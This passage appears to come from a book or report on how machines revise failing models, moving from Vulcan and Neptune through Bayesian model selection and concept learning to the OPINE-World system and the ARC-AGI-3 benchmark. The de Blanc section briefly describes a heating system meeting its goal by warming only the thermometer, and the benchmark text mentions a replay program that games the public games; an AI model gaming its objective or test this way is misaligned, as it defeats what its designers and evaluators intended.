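where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the Sun, c the speed of light, a the orbit's average radius and e a measure of how stretched the orbit is. Astronomers and physicists had measured all of these for other purposes. For Mercury the formula gives 0.1035 arcseconds an orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits a century, so the total is 43.0.

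### What anyone could have known

Le Verrier had good reasons to look for Vulcan in 1859. Thirteen years earlier the same method had found Neptune, and nobody had a rival theory of gravity that did better. Mercury's unexplained advance was also less than 1% of the total, so a small overlooked body might have caused it.

But the planet he announced was too small to explain the displacement of Mercury's perihelion. Lescarbault's spot suggested a body with about 1/17 of Mercury's mass. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) calculates that Vulcan would have needed 1.6 times Mercury's mass, which would have made it about as easy to see as Mercury, perhaps even in antiquity. Le Verrier had thought it unlikely that astronomers had missed so large a planet, so he also suggested a belt of small bodies. A careful reader in 1860 could therefore have doubted Vulcan without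 knowing about relativity.

That reader could not have known that gravity itself needed a new theory. In both cases a planet strayed slightly from its calculated path, and neither the size nor the shape of Mercury's error showed that it was the more serious one. When a prediction fails, a system therefore usually has to try repairs before it can tell whether the case meets Kott and Alberts' condition that no drastically new model is needed.

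### Which assumption is wrong

The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem explained why a failed prediction leaves so much open. A theory rarely predicts anything by itself. Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, sets out the logic for Newton's theory, T, and the extra assumptions, A, that an astronomer needs in order to calculate an orbit:

If T and A are both true, we will observe O. We do not observe O. So T and A are not both true.

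The extra assumptions include that there are a certain number of planets and that no important force except gravity acts on them. The logic doesn't determine whether T or A is at fault. Likewise, the changing labels in Tempe weren't enough to identify which part of the car's system was at fault.

Some claims can be tested on their own. Gillies points out that if enough of a planet's positions lie off an ellipse, they refute Kepler's law that planets move in ellipses without any further theory. Engineers can likewise design a system with parts that they can test separately.

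Duhem thought that scientists decide which assumption is at fault by "good sense", a trained judgement that goes beyond logic. His own record gives reason to doubt it. He had written that Newton's law of gravity was provisional, yet in 1915 he attacked relativity in a wartime booklet that blamed it on the German mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* also uses the two planets to argue that good sense offers little help.

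The philosopher W. V. O. Quine observed that people usually change as few of their beliefs as they can, starting with those they rely on least. This rule favors adding a planet over changing the theory of gravity, because a new planet disturbs much less of what we believe. That was the right choice for explaining Uranus's orbit but the wrong one for Mercury's, which required a new theory of gravity. The rule is sensible for deciding what to try first, but it doesn't specify when to stop repairing a model and replace it.

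### Repairs that predict something new

Karl Popper, who thought that scientists should try hard to refute their theories, described proposing the new planet as an attempt to protect Newton's theory from refutation. Imre Lakatos used the episode to argue against him. *Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence* (Lahav and Massimi, 2014) summarises Lakatos's view that a research programme has a hard core, here Newton's laws, and a protective belt of other assumptions, such as the number of planets. Scientists normally repair the belt. The programme is progressive if its repairs yield new predictions that come true, and degenerating if the predictions fail.

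Neptune passes easily, because the repair predicted where Galle would find the planet. Vulcan is a harder case because it also made a new prediction. It wasn't a mere excuse when Le Verrier proposed it, but it became one as he kept changing the orbit each time Vulcan failed to cross the Sun when predicted. Hall's exponent gave wrong predictions for the other planets. General relativity predicted that starlight passing the edge of the Sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, and the eclipse expeditions of 1919 reported reasonably good agreement.

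Lakatos's test sorts all four correctly, but only after the results are in, and it sets no time limit on waiting for them. Someone using it on a machine has to set a deadline and write down the prediction before seeing the results. Otherwise, each failure will seem to need just one more adjustment.

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn puts more weight on the accumulation of anomalies. In his account, scientists work within a paradigm, meaning a theory together with its methods and standards, until growing numbers of anomalies produce a crisis and then a revolution. Lahav and Massimi object that Kuhn didn't say how many anomalies it takes. The cases of Uranus and Mercury give no reason to think that counting would help. Uranus departed from its predicted orbit for decades without requiring a new theory, while Mercury's tiny error, which did require one, was a single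 anomaly in a theory that had just had its greatest success.

Kuhn argues more convincingly that scientists don't give up a paradigm until they have another. Astronomers lived with Mercury's anomaly for 56 years, and even after the Vulcan hypothesis lost support, they had no better theory than Newton's. Kuhn's claim that rival paradigms share no common measure is harder to accept here. Newton's theory and Einstein's both predict the precession of Mercury's orbit in arcseconds, so a statistician can compare them.

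### How adjustable numbers count against a model

Choosing whichever model fits best would nearly always favour repair, because someone who adds an adjustable number to a model can make it fit at least as well as before. A fairer measure is the marginal likelihood, which is the probability that a model gave the data before anyone used those data to set its numbers:

P(data | model) = ∫ P(data | θ, model) × P(θ | model) dθ

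Here θ is the adjustable number, and the integral averages the fit over every value θ could have, giving more weight to values that seemed more plausible beforehand. A model that could have accommodated almost any result spreads its probability thinly, so it gives little to the result that occurred. Nuclear TALENT's *Bayesian model selection*, a physics course, describes the resulting penalty as roughly the range of θ that the data allow divided by the range allowed beforehand. If θ could have been anywhere in a range of 100 and the data narrow it to a range of 5, the model's best fit counts for a twentieth as much.

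The effect doesn't need a formula with adjustable numbers. Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, imagine a friend known for pranks who tosses a coin and keeps winning on heads. Five heads in a row are certain with a two-headed coin but have a probability of 1/32 with a fair one. Both explanations fit, but the evidence favours the trick coin by 32 to 1.

They then apply the method to Mercury, as a statistician might have done in the early 1920s. Their data come from Charles Lane Poor, an astronomer who opposed relativity. He gave the unexplained advance as 41.6 arcseconds a century, with an error equivalent to a standard deviation of 2.0, and Einstein's prediction as 42.9. The rival to Einstein's theory is a "fudged" Newtonian theory with one adjustable number, such as Hall's exponent.

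If Einstein is right, measurements should follow a bell curve centred on 42.9 with a standard deviation of 2.0. At 41.6 the height of that curve, called the probability density, is 0.16.

The fudged theory could have produced an advance or a retreat of almost any size. Jefferys and Berger centre its predictions on zero, because large departures from Newton were less believable than small ones. They set the standard deviation at 50, because an effect much above 100 arcseconds would also have shown up in the orbits of Venus, the Earth and Mars. Measurement error widens this slightly, to √(50² + 2²) = 50.04. At 41.6 the height of this much flatter curve is only 0.0056. The ratio of the two, called the Bayes factor, is

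B = 0.16 / 0.0056 ≈ 28.6

in favour of Einstein. A comparison of best fits would have gone the other way. Someone free to choose the exponent can make the fudged theory predict 41.6 exactly, which gives a density of 0.20.

The seemingly arbitrary choice of 50 for the standard deviation matters little. Jefferys and Berger show that the ratio is at least 27.76 whatever standard deviation is used. The ratio stays above about 15 for any curve, bell-shaped or not, that is symmetrical about zero and falls away on both sides.

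Centring the fudged theory's predictions on zero matters much more. If a supporter of the theory who already knows about Mercury centres them on 43, with a standard deviation of 5, Einstein's advantage drops to about 2 to 1. The penalty works only if people set the range without using the data they want to explain. A machine that sets its ranges from its latest errors will hardly penalise its own repairs.

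A Bayes factor also has to be combined with the theories' prior probabilities. If the two theories start at even odds, general relativity ends with a probability of 96.6%. The blog post *Ockham's Razor* (2012) repeats the calculation with a prior of 10% for general relativity and gets 76%. With a prior of 1%, the result is about 22%. After two centuries of success for Newton's theory, an astronomer could reasonably have started near 1% and waited for the eclipse results.

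This penalty does not depend on a preference for simple models. In an exchange posted as *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), the physicist David MacKay agreed that favouring simpler models for some arbitrary reason is "deluded and dangerous", but argued that honest Bayesian modelling penalises unneeded flexibility whether or not the modeller intends it.

The method also doesn't always favour the theory with fewer adjustable numbers. Le Verrier's hypothesis of an unseen planet had several, including the planet's mass and the shape of its orbit, and each one counted against it. But the hypothesis also predicted the planet's direction in the sky. An undiscovered planet unrelated to the errors in Uranus's expected positions would have had only about a 1 in 200 chance of lying within 52 arcminutes of that direction.

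Like Bayes's rule, the marginal likelihood can only rank the theories already under consideration. In 1900 the candidate explanations for Mercury's orbit would have included Vulcan and Hall's exponent, both of which were wrong.

### Grades of novelty

AI researchers have tried to classify in advance the changes a machine might have to cope with. In 2020 Pat Langley set out the problem of open-world learning, in which an agent has to keep working after a sudden and lasting change in its environment. Langley argued that researchers had studied the necessary abilities separately but had not combined them in a single system. SAIL-ON, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, used a scale of novelty that went from new objects, agents and actions, through new relations and interactions, to new environments, goals and events.

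Terrance Boult and colleagues proposed a more formal framework for novelty in 2021. They distinguish novelty in the world from novelty in what an agent's sensors report, and ask separately whether the novelty makes the agent perform worse. By these definitions, something can be new to an agent without being new in the world, as Neptune was when astronomers discovered it.

On the SAIL-ON scale, Neptune would be a new object, and relativity would rank much higher, as a change in the rules of the environment. The scale is useful to someone designing a test, who knows what has changed because they changed it. It is much less useful to the machine, because a grade describes the cause of a misfit, and a system that has just noticed a misfit doesn't yet know the cause. If, like Le Verrier, it assumes the lowest grade that would explain the error, it will sometimes be right and sometimes wrong.

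A machine also can't work out the consequences of every possible explanation before choosing one. *Towards Strong AI* (2024), which uses the discovery of Neptune as a case study, suggests that Le Verrier and Adams probably thought a planet was more plausible than the alternatives before they calculated its position, which took Le Verrier months. A machine therefore needs to rank explanations well, and a list of grades ranks them only crudely.

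The question about performance is the most practical part of Boult's framework. An almanac-maker who needed only Mercury's position could have added 43 arcseconds a century by hand and ignored the cause. Such a patch is harmless as long as everyone remembers it is a patch and nobody applies it to another planet, such as Venus.

### The cost of changing too soon or too late

Vulcan shows the harm of holding on to a repair. Astronomers were still searching for the planet during eclipses almost half a century after Le Verrier announced it. In a machine, the harm can come sooner, because the system acts on the wrong model while its engineers keep adjusting it.

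Replacing a model too soon can be just as bad. If astronomers had given up Newton's law over Uranus, they would have discarded a theory that worked for the other planets and had no reason to search for Neptune. Physicists faced a similar choice in the 1930s, when some energy and angular momentum seemed to vanish in beta decay, a form of radioactivity. Niels Bohr was prepared to consider that the conservation laws failed. Wolfgang Pauli kept the laws and proposed an unseen particle, the neutrino, which experimenters did not detect until 1956.

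The failure to find Vulcan was stronger evidence against it than the early failure to find the neutrino, because astronomers had telescopes that should have shown them a planet of the necessary size, while nobody could have detected a neutrino before nuclear reactors produced them in huge numbers. The length of the wait alone doesn't separate the good repair from the bad one, since supporters of the neutrino waited more than twenty years and supporters of Vulcan waited nearly fifty.

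How much a failed search should lower confidence in a repair depends on how likely the search was to find the missing thing. In an invented example, people are 90% confident in a repair, and three searches fail to find the missing thing. Their confidence should fall to about 7% if each search had an 80% chance of finding it, but stay at about 90% if each had a 1% chance.

Cosmologists now face the same choice, because galaxies rotate as though they contain far more matter than anyone can see. Lahav and Massimi compare proposing dark matter to proposing Neptune, and modifying the theory of gravity to replacing Newton's theory with relativity. They think general relativity's record justifies keeping it for now.

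How sure a person should be before replacing a model depends on what each mistake would cost. If P is the probability that the model's central rules are wrong, replacing it is the better bet when

P > cost of a needless replacement / (cost of a needless replacement + cost of keeping a wrong model)

Suppose that needlessly replacing the software behind a trackside sensor would waste 10 days of testing, and keeping a wrong model would cause 40 days of false alarms. The engineers should switch once P passes 20%. If the two figures were swapped, they should wait for 80%. They can limit the harm from a mistaken switch by running the new model alongside the old one before relying on it. They may also be able to keep the old model for the cases it handles well, as engineers still use Newton's theory for most purposes.

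### A short procedure

1. Check the observations and redo the calculation, as Le Verrier did before he proposed anything.
2. List the assumptions behind the failed prediction, including those about sensors, and test separately any that can stand alone.
3. Try the repair that disturbs least. Write down what else it predicts, and check it against data that played no part in designing it.
4. Decide in advance which search would find the missing thing, and how likely that search is to succeed. If a good search fails, drop the repair instead of adjusting it again.
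5. Compare the surviving repairs with any replacement by their marginal likelihoods, using ranges fixed beforehand and all the data that the old model explained.
6. Replace the model when the probability that its central rules are wrong passes the threshold set by the two costs. If there is no replacement yet, keep the old model with a clearly labelled patch, restrict it to the conditions where it still works, and start building a new one.

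## Building a model with new concepts

An engineer who sees that a heating controller's model can't represent an open window can add that concept to the model. A machine working alone would have to come up with the concept on its own. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that no learner can do this by testing hypotheses, because a learner can't test a hypothesis it can't state.

### Fodor's argument

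On a common account of learning, a child learns what a chair is by guessing what makes something a chair and checking the guess against examples. But the guess has the form "something is a chair if and only if...", so it already uses the concept that the child supposedly lacks. Deigan (2021), in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, calls this problem "Fodor's Circle". Testing a hypothesis about a concept requires already having the concept, and nobody can learn a concept they already have, so nobody can learn a concept by testing hypotheses.

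*Fodor on concepts* (2013), a post on a linguistics blog, explains that the argument allows for new combinations of existing concepts. Few people outside the Netherlands know of fierljeppen, a sport in which people vault across a canal on a long pole, but that description is enough to teach them the concept because they already have the concepts of a sport, a canal and a pole. Fodor's argument concerns the basic concepts, or primitives, that people combine. He also held that most ordinary words express primitives, and concluded that people are born with concepts such as CARBURETOR.

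Few people accept that conclusion, but the argument has a more modest version. Lecture notes from the University of Warwick quote Fodor's claim that nobody can learn a language with more expressive power than one they already know. For a machine, this would mean that its designers' choice of representation permanently limits the models it can build.

### Learning a symbol before its meaning

The psychologist Susan Carey argues in *Precis of the origin of concepts* (2011) that children acquire systems of concepts more powerful than the ones they started with, through a process called Quinian bootstrapping, after W. V. O. Quine. She rejects the assumption that all learning consists of testing hypotheses.

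Counting is the main example. A young child first learns "one, two, three, four, five" as a list of sounds. Over many months, the child works out what "one" means, then "two", then "three". At some point, the child notices that moving one word along the list corresponds to adding one object, and from then on "seven" has a meaning too. Until then, the word was a placeholder with a position in the list but no other content, and the child never had to state a hypothesis about seven in advance. Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, argues that learning can produce primitives that no combination of earlier concepts defines.

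The philosopher Georges Rey objects that this account doesn't address a puzzle about induction. The child's experience with "one", "two" and "three" also fits other rules, such as one on which the words start again from one after "six". If the child settles on the right rule, perhaps the child could already represent it. Spelke (2011), in *Quinian bootstrapping or Fodorian combination*, also uses number to cast doubt on Carey's account, and considers other ways language could help children combine concepts they already have.

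Carey's example shows that a learner can use a symbol productively before its meaning is complete. This ability is useful for machines, whether or not the finished concept was somehow available from the start.

### What a learner could express and what it considers

Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, calls Fodor's point "true but trivial". Perfors distinguishes the latent hypothesis space, which contains everything a learner could represent, from the explicit hypothesis space, which contains what it is considering. An English typewriter with endless paper could produce *The Tempest*, so the play is in its latent space, but nobody can read or edit the play until somebody types it. A poem in Russian letters is outside that latent space because the typewriter could never produce it.

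On this view, learning moves hypotheses from the latent space to the explicit one and then tests them. It never adds anything to the latent space, but Perfors argues that no explainable form of learning could. If a rule added hypotheses, the rule would already define a larger latent space containing everything it could produce. The only alternative is for hypotheses to appear at random, without explanation.

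In Perfors's terms, a system's available models are the explicit ones, so a model can be new to the system even though its designers gave it the means to express that model. This answers Fodor's puzzle, but someone judging a machine still needs to know whether the right model is in its latent space and whether the machine is likely to find it in time, since a model that the machine can express but is unlikely to find is of little use.

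### Learning as programming

*The Child as Hacker* (Rule, Tenenbaum and Piantadosi, 2020) suggests that a learner's concepts are like a programming language and that learning is like writing programs in it. For example, a learner might combine CAUSE, GO and UP to make LIFT. A general-purpose programming language can express any computation, so its latent space hardly needs to be larger. Learners can still add primitives and drop old ones, which in effect gives them a new language.

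Adding a concept to such a language as a new primitive can make a useful program far easier to find, even though the language could already express that program. Suppose a language has ten symbols, and the program a machine needs is twelve symbols long. There are a trillion strings of that length. If the program repeats one four-symbol piece three times, and the machine has already given that piece a name, the program is only three symbols long. With eleven symbols to choose from, there are 1,331 strings of that length.

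Most formal models of this kind look for the shortest program that fits the data. Rule and colleagues think people do much more, just as programmers also debug, reorganise and generalise their code, write libraries and invent new languages. In a later thesis, Rule found that the length of a concept's description helped predict how well people learned it, but that predictions were much better when they also included features such as recursion and counting. A model designed around these programming habits predicted human performance better than several alternatives.

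### Every computable model at once

Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, takes the large latent space to its limit. It considers every program that could have produced the observations so far and gives shorter programs more weight. If x is the string of observations, written in ones and zeros, its probability is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x. Each extra bit in a program halves its weight, so a program ten bits longer than another counts for about a thousandth as much. The probability that the next digit is a 1 is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x), after a small correction that makes the probabilities add up to one.

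Such a predictor gives every computable model some weight before the first observation arrives, including the open window, the generator beside the track and any workable simulation of general relativity. It therefore never has to add a new computable model, and ordinary Bayesian updating is enough. The method also guarantees that if the shortest program describing the true source is 100 bits long, the squared errors in the predicted probabilities will add up to no more than about 35 on average, however long the sequence gets.

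Bayesians often reason as if they had every hypothesis from the start. *Problem of old evidence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the example of general relativity and the orbit of Mercury. Astronomers were already certain of Mercury's motion when Einstein explained it, so it's unclear how that motion could raise the probability of his theory. According to the post, Bayesians typically ignore when each hypothesis was proposed and judge them all on all the evidence.

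No real machine can do this, because nothing can compute M(x) exactly. A program that has printed nothing for a year may be about to print the next digit or may run forever, and no general procedure can determine which. Limiting program length doesn't help enough, because there are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, and a machine that tested a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all.

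A machine inside the world also generally can't hold a complete description of it, because the machine's memory is only one part of the world that the description would have to cover. Solomonoff's predictor can't represent itself either. It isn't computable, so its list of programs doesn't include it and generally doesn't include a world whose events depend on its predictions.

The weights also depend on the programming language, because a concept that takes one symbol in one language may take thousands in another. This stops mattering with unlimited data, but a machine that has just entered an unfamiliar environment has little data. Real systems therefore have to consider a small set of models and extend it when necessary, and they need a rule for adjusting their beliefs when they extend it.

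### What happens to the old probabilities

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) proposes that when a new possibility is added to a model, the old ones should keep their relative probabilities. Ordinary updating follows the same principle when it rules a possibility out. Suppose a sensor system gives a vehicle 60%, an animal 30% and a person on foot 10%. If it rules out the person, the vehicle rises to 67% and the animal to 33%, so the vehicle is still twice as probable as the animal. If an engineer instead points out that the source might be a generator, and the system gives that idea a probability of q, it should multiply each old probability by 1 − q. With q at 50%, the vehicle falls to 30%, the animal to 15% and the person to 5%.

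Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice. They define a state of the world as a complete list of what each possible action would lead to. Suppose an engineer can clamp a pump or cool it, and either action can leave the pump working or overheating. Then there are four states. If the engineer learns that a pump can also seize up, there are nine. Karni and Vierø's main assumption is that the discovery shouldn't change the engineer's preference between two plans that differ only in the original four states. Together with standard assumptions about rational choice, this implies that the ratios between the probabilities of those four states stay fixed.

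Their framework also covers discoveries that link familiar things. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, without knowing that mosquitoes bred in the water and spread yellow fever. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease but hadn't considered that the bowls could lead to the disease. Reverse Bayesianism can represent this discovery, but Bayes's rule can't because it can't raise a probability from zero.

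The rule doesn't determine q. Karni and Vierø defend this by noting that ordinary Bayesianism doesn't determine its starting probabilities either. The rule also doesn't account for the information a discovery can carry about the old possibilities. If the engineer mentions the generator because road works have started nearby, vehicles should become more probable relative to animals. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extended the theory to discoveries that rule out some of the old possibilities.

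Wenmackers and Romeijn propose calculating q from evidence the system already has. Their food inspector was deciding whether a kitchen was careful or careless when all five dishes tested positive. She then thought that the test strips might be contaminated. The probability of this new hypothesis comes from the catch-all. The inspector gives it the prior she would have given it at the start, then applies Bayes's rule to the five results. Contaminated strips would certainly give five positives, so the new hypothesis has a likelihood of 1, compared with 0.00032 for a careless kitchen. The table shows the result for two priors.

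| | Before the new hypothesis | Contamination as likely as the others at the start | Contamination given a prior of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful kitchen | 0.00003% | 0.00000001% | 0.000004% |
| Careless kitchen | Almost 100% | 0.03% | 14% |
| Contaminated strips | Not considered | 99.97% | 86% |

The careless kitchen remains about three million times as probable as the careful one in every column. These figures all assume that the truth is on the inspector's list, since she still has no number for the catch-all. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest that she normally leave the catch-all out of her calculations and bring it back only when she has a new hypothesis to add.

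Letting old evidence count in favor of a new hypothesis creates a problem, because anyone can invent a hypothesis that fits the past perfectly. "The first five strips will be positive and all the others negative" also has a likelihood of 1. Sterkenburg and De Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, show that Wenmackers and Romeijn's method lacks the standard Bayesian guarantee that a learner's predictions will eventually agree with those of the true hypothesis. An endless supply of hypotheses tailored to past evidence can prevent that agreement.

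Their alternative restores a version of the guarantee by giving a new hypothesis no advantage from earlier evidence. The inspector would then have to test the idea on new evidence, for example by dipping a strip in sterile water. This seems too strict for a person who has one good idea for independent reasons, but it is a sensible precaution for a machine that generates thousands of hypotheses, since some will fit the earlier evidence by luck.

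### Adding and pruning hidden states

These rules apply only after a system has a new hypothesis. In active inference, a system can get new hypotheses by growing its model one piece at a time. It compares the causes already in its model with a spare hidden state, which is a possible cause with no settled description.

The generator beside the track shows how this works. The sensor recorded hard shaking in 50 of 100 seconds. The best existing model, the animal, predicts hard shaking in 30% of seconds and gives the record a probability of 0.3⁵⁰ × 0.7⁵⁰, or 1.3 × 10⁻³⁴. The spare state starts with no view about how often hard shaking occurs, so every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Averaging over those rates gives a record with k hard seconds out of n a probability of

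k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

For 50 out of 100, this is 9.8 × 10⁻³², about 760 times the figure for the animal. If the designers set the odds against a new cause at 100 to 1, the odds still favour adding one by about 8 to 1. After only 20 seconds, with 10 of them hard, the evidence would have favoured the spare state by just 1.5 to 1, and the system would have kept its old model. Large active inference models usually can't calculate these probabilities exactly, so they compare approximations called free energies.

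A system that only adds states will end up with too many, so it also has to prune. A common method, Bayesian model reduction, scores a simpler model using the results from the fuller one:

P(data | simpler) / P(data | fuller) = average of (simpler prior / fuller prior)

The system averages over the fuller model's posterior distribution, so it doesn't have to fit the simpler model from scratch.

Suppose the system made one new state for the first recording and another for a later recording with 52 hard seconds out of 100. The evidence favours a single shared state over two by about 5.5 to 1, so the system should merge the two states. If the later recording had 80 hard seconds, the evidence would favour keeping both states by about 3,700 to 1.

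The new state is a placeholder, much like the child's "seven". At first it stands only for something that shakes the ground about half the time. It becomes more like the concept of a generator as the system connects it with other facts, for example that the source stays in one place and that the shaking stops when somebody flips a switch. But the system can add only the kinds of pieces its designers allowed for. A program that can add causes but not patterns in time will never learn that the generator shakes the ground every other second.

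### Rewriting the model as a program

A system that writes its model as a computer program has a much larger space to search. It needs a way to find promising programs and to detect when its current concepts aren't enough. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes a system that does both, and tests it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games without instructions. The system is given a grid of coloured cells and the actions it can take, but has to work out what the objects are, what the actions do and what counts as winning.

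OPINE-World uses a large language model to maintain three descriptions of the game. Written notes record guesses and open questions, such as whether an object's colour matters. A table counts what has happened to each type of object after each action. A Python program predicts the next state exactly and can simulate plans. The notes can hold half-formed ideas that the program can't run yet.

The system then repeats four steps:

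1. It turns the picture into a list of objects with types, properties and relations.
2. It updates the table and revises the notes.
3. It checks the program against every move recorded so far. If a prediction is wrong, the language model rewrites the program until it reproduces the whole record.
4. It acts, either to reach the goal or to learn something, and stops a plan as soon as a prediction fails.

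A table of past moves would pass the check in the third step, just as LOOK-UP would pass a test on its own entries. The software therefore rejects programs that read the file of recorded moves. A separate reviewer also periodically looks for rules that fit only one layout.

Failed plans reveal some of the model's mistakes. But a plan can't include an effect that the model has no way to represent, so a system that only pursues its goal may never discover that effect. Courtis and colleagues look for these gaps in the table. They assume that the games have no randomness, so if the same action on the same type of object has different results, the model is probably missing a distinction.

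One of their examples is a player who presses "right" ten times, moves six times and stays put four times. The system measures how mixed the results are on a scale where 0 means completely predictable and 1 means as unpredictable as possible. It adds one imaginary observation of each result, so that a small sample doesn't look more certain than it is. The score is then

−( (7/12) ln(7/12) + (5/12) ln(5/12) ) / ln 2 ≈ 0.98

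Suppose the language model proposes a new property, "there is a wall to the right". The player moved in all six attempts without a wall and stayed put in all four attempts with one. The scores for these two groups are 0.54 and 0.65, and their average, weighted by the number of attempts, is 0.59. The system accepts a new property if it lowers the score by at least 0.05 and produces at least one group with three or more observations that nearly all agree. "Wall to the right" easily meets both conditions. If no proposed property separates the results, the mixed entry stays near the top of the list of things to explore.

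A high score doesn't show what is wrong. The system may have too few observations, may have put two kinds of object under one type, may have misread the picture, or may be missing something that happened earlier in the game. Courtis and colleagues call the overall score "ontology error" in their records, but they acknowledge that it responds to all of these problems. A proposed distinction is a way to test one of these explanations.

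The benchmark's score compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people need. On the 25 public games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% on its own. With OPINE-World, it scored 78.4% and completed 20 games. GPT-5.5 went from 0.5% to 84.3% with OPINE-World and completed 21. The best of four other systems that used GPT-5.5 scored 63.7%.

Removing the table of effects cut the Claude version's score to 58.2% and the number of completed games to 12. So the other parts of the system account for most of the improvement over the language model alone, but the table still made a large difference. In the nine games where the two versions completed different numbers of levels, the full system discovered 920 distinct effects and the reduced one 449. Both wrote programs that accounted for nearly all the effects they had seen. The reduced version fell behind because it kept repeating familiar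 actions and so missed the effects it needed to explain.

Another experiment shows how settling on concepts too early can hurt a model. The researchers gave several versions of the system the same recorded moves from one game. The version that had to write separate rules for each type of object made the worst predictions on new moves. Effects that involved several objects didn't fit under any one type, and when the system chose the wrong types, repairing the program took a lot of work. Without its written notes, the system also needed more actions and more rewriting for each level, because it had to reconstruct why it had introduced its rules.

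The system's concepts were new to its model of the game, but many of them, such as walls, keys and doors, were already in the language model's training data. In Perfors's terms, OPINE-World is good at moving concepts from the latent space to the explicit one. These games give little evidence about whether the system can form concepts that nobody has written down.

The method also depends on the games being predictable. If a game involves chance, the same action can have different results, and the system would waste effort looking for a hidden distinction to explain them. Courtis and colleagues say that random or continuous environments would require substantial changes. Even in a predictable game, a program that reproduces every past move can be wrong about an object that the system has never touched.

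### Goals in an abandoned vocabulary

A machine that replaces its model may also lose the terms people used to define its goal. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of a machine that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the machine adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic items, it can no longer work out how well a situation meets its goal.

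Defining the machine's goal in terms of its sensor readings would avoid this, since the sensors stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this approach because people care about the world, not the readings. A heating system whose goal is a 20-degree reading could succeed by warming only the thermometer.

De Blanc instead proposes translating the new model's states into the old ones. Suppose a robot thinks it is in a corridor with four positions. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five positions, so it must decide how much to value each of them.

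The method looks for a mapping, φ, that gives the probability that each new state corresponds to each old one, and a second mapping in the other direction. Good mappings let either model imitate the other. If the robot translates a new position into the old model, predicts a move there and translates the answer back, the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings. De Blanc's program adjusts both mappings to make the total mismatch as small as possible, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it maps to:

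new value(s) = Σ φ(old state | s) × old value(old state)

The table shows the best mapping from ten runs. The last column applies that mapping to the goal of standing in the old second position, which de Blanc didn't consider.

| New position | Matching old position | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
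| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The robot still heads for the right end, as most people would want. The other goal is less clear because the middle position now counts as half a success, and neither model shows whether the person who set the goal would agree.

De Blanc presents the method as a starting point. It works only for models with a finite number of states and for machines whose sensors and actions stay the same, and it takes too much computation for large models. It also uses only the structure of the two models, which may not contain what people cared about. Suppose a system opens a gate for "vehicles", and its new model divides them into ambulances and lorries. If the two behave alike as far as the system can tell, the mapping will give them the same value, even if the designers meant only ambulances. A system that extends its vocabulary should therefore tell its operators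 which goals and safety rules use the terms it has changed, and get their approval before it acts on its own translation of them.

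## Testing machines in unfamiliar environments

Testing whether a machine can build a new model requires putting it in an unfamiliar world without explaining the rules or the goal. ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games that OPINE-World played, does this. Of Wu's two systems, it tests for the one that can draw a new map. The best scores rose from under 1% to 100% during 2026, but they depend heavily on the software around the AI model, and the games may not require concepts that the machines lacked.

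### Games without instructions

ARC Prize, a foundation that runs AI reasoning competitions, launched the test on 25 March 2026 and describes its design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between moves. Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and in later ones the player must combine what they have learned.

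The test targets four abilities. Exploration means acting to get information the game doesn't otherwise show. Modelling means turning observations into rules that predict what will happen next. Goal-setting means working out what counts as winning. Planning and execution means finding a way to reach that goal and correcting the plan when something unexpected happens.

The designers built the games from only a few basic ideas that they think people can grasp without special knowledge: objects persist and collide, shapes have symmetries and insides, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". To keep the games different, the designers asked whether one program could solve two of them while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. If so, the games were probably too similar. Ten people tried each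 game, and the designers considered including it only if at least two of them completed every level.

Of the 135 games, 25 are public and the rest are private. The public games are easier. A high score on them proves little by itself because developers can tailor a system to games they have seen. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, which makes it a form of LOOK-UP.

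### Counting actions

The score for a completed level depends on how many actions the system took compared with people:

level score = (people's actions / system's actions)²

"People's actions" means roughly the median number of actions among people who finished the level. A system that takes twice as many gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%, but testers stop a system after five times the human number. A system gets a little extra credit for using fewer actions than people. Later levels count for more, with weights of 1 to 5 in a five-level game. A system that completes only the first three levels, using twice as many actions as people on each, scores (1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 / 15, or 10%.

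A system can score low because it never worked out the game or because it worked it out slowly. Most people would also score below 100%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The human baseline excludes people who gave up on a level, and the squared formula penalizes slow players heavily.

The formula counts only moves in the game, so reasoning longer before a move doesn't lower a system's score. The score measures how few experiments a system needs, which matters if experiments are dangerous or expensive, but not how much reasoning or money it uses.

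### The first results

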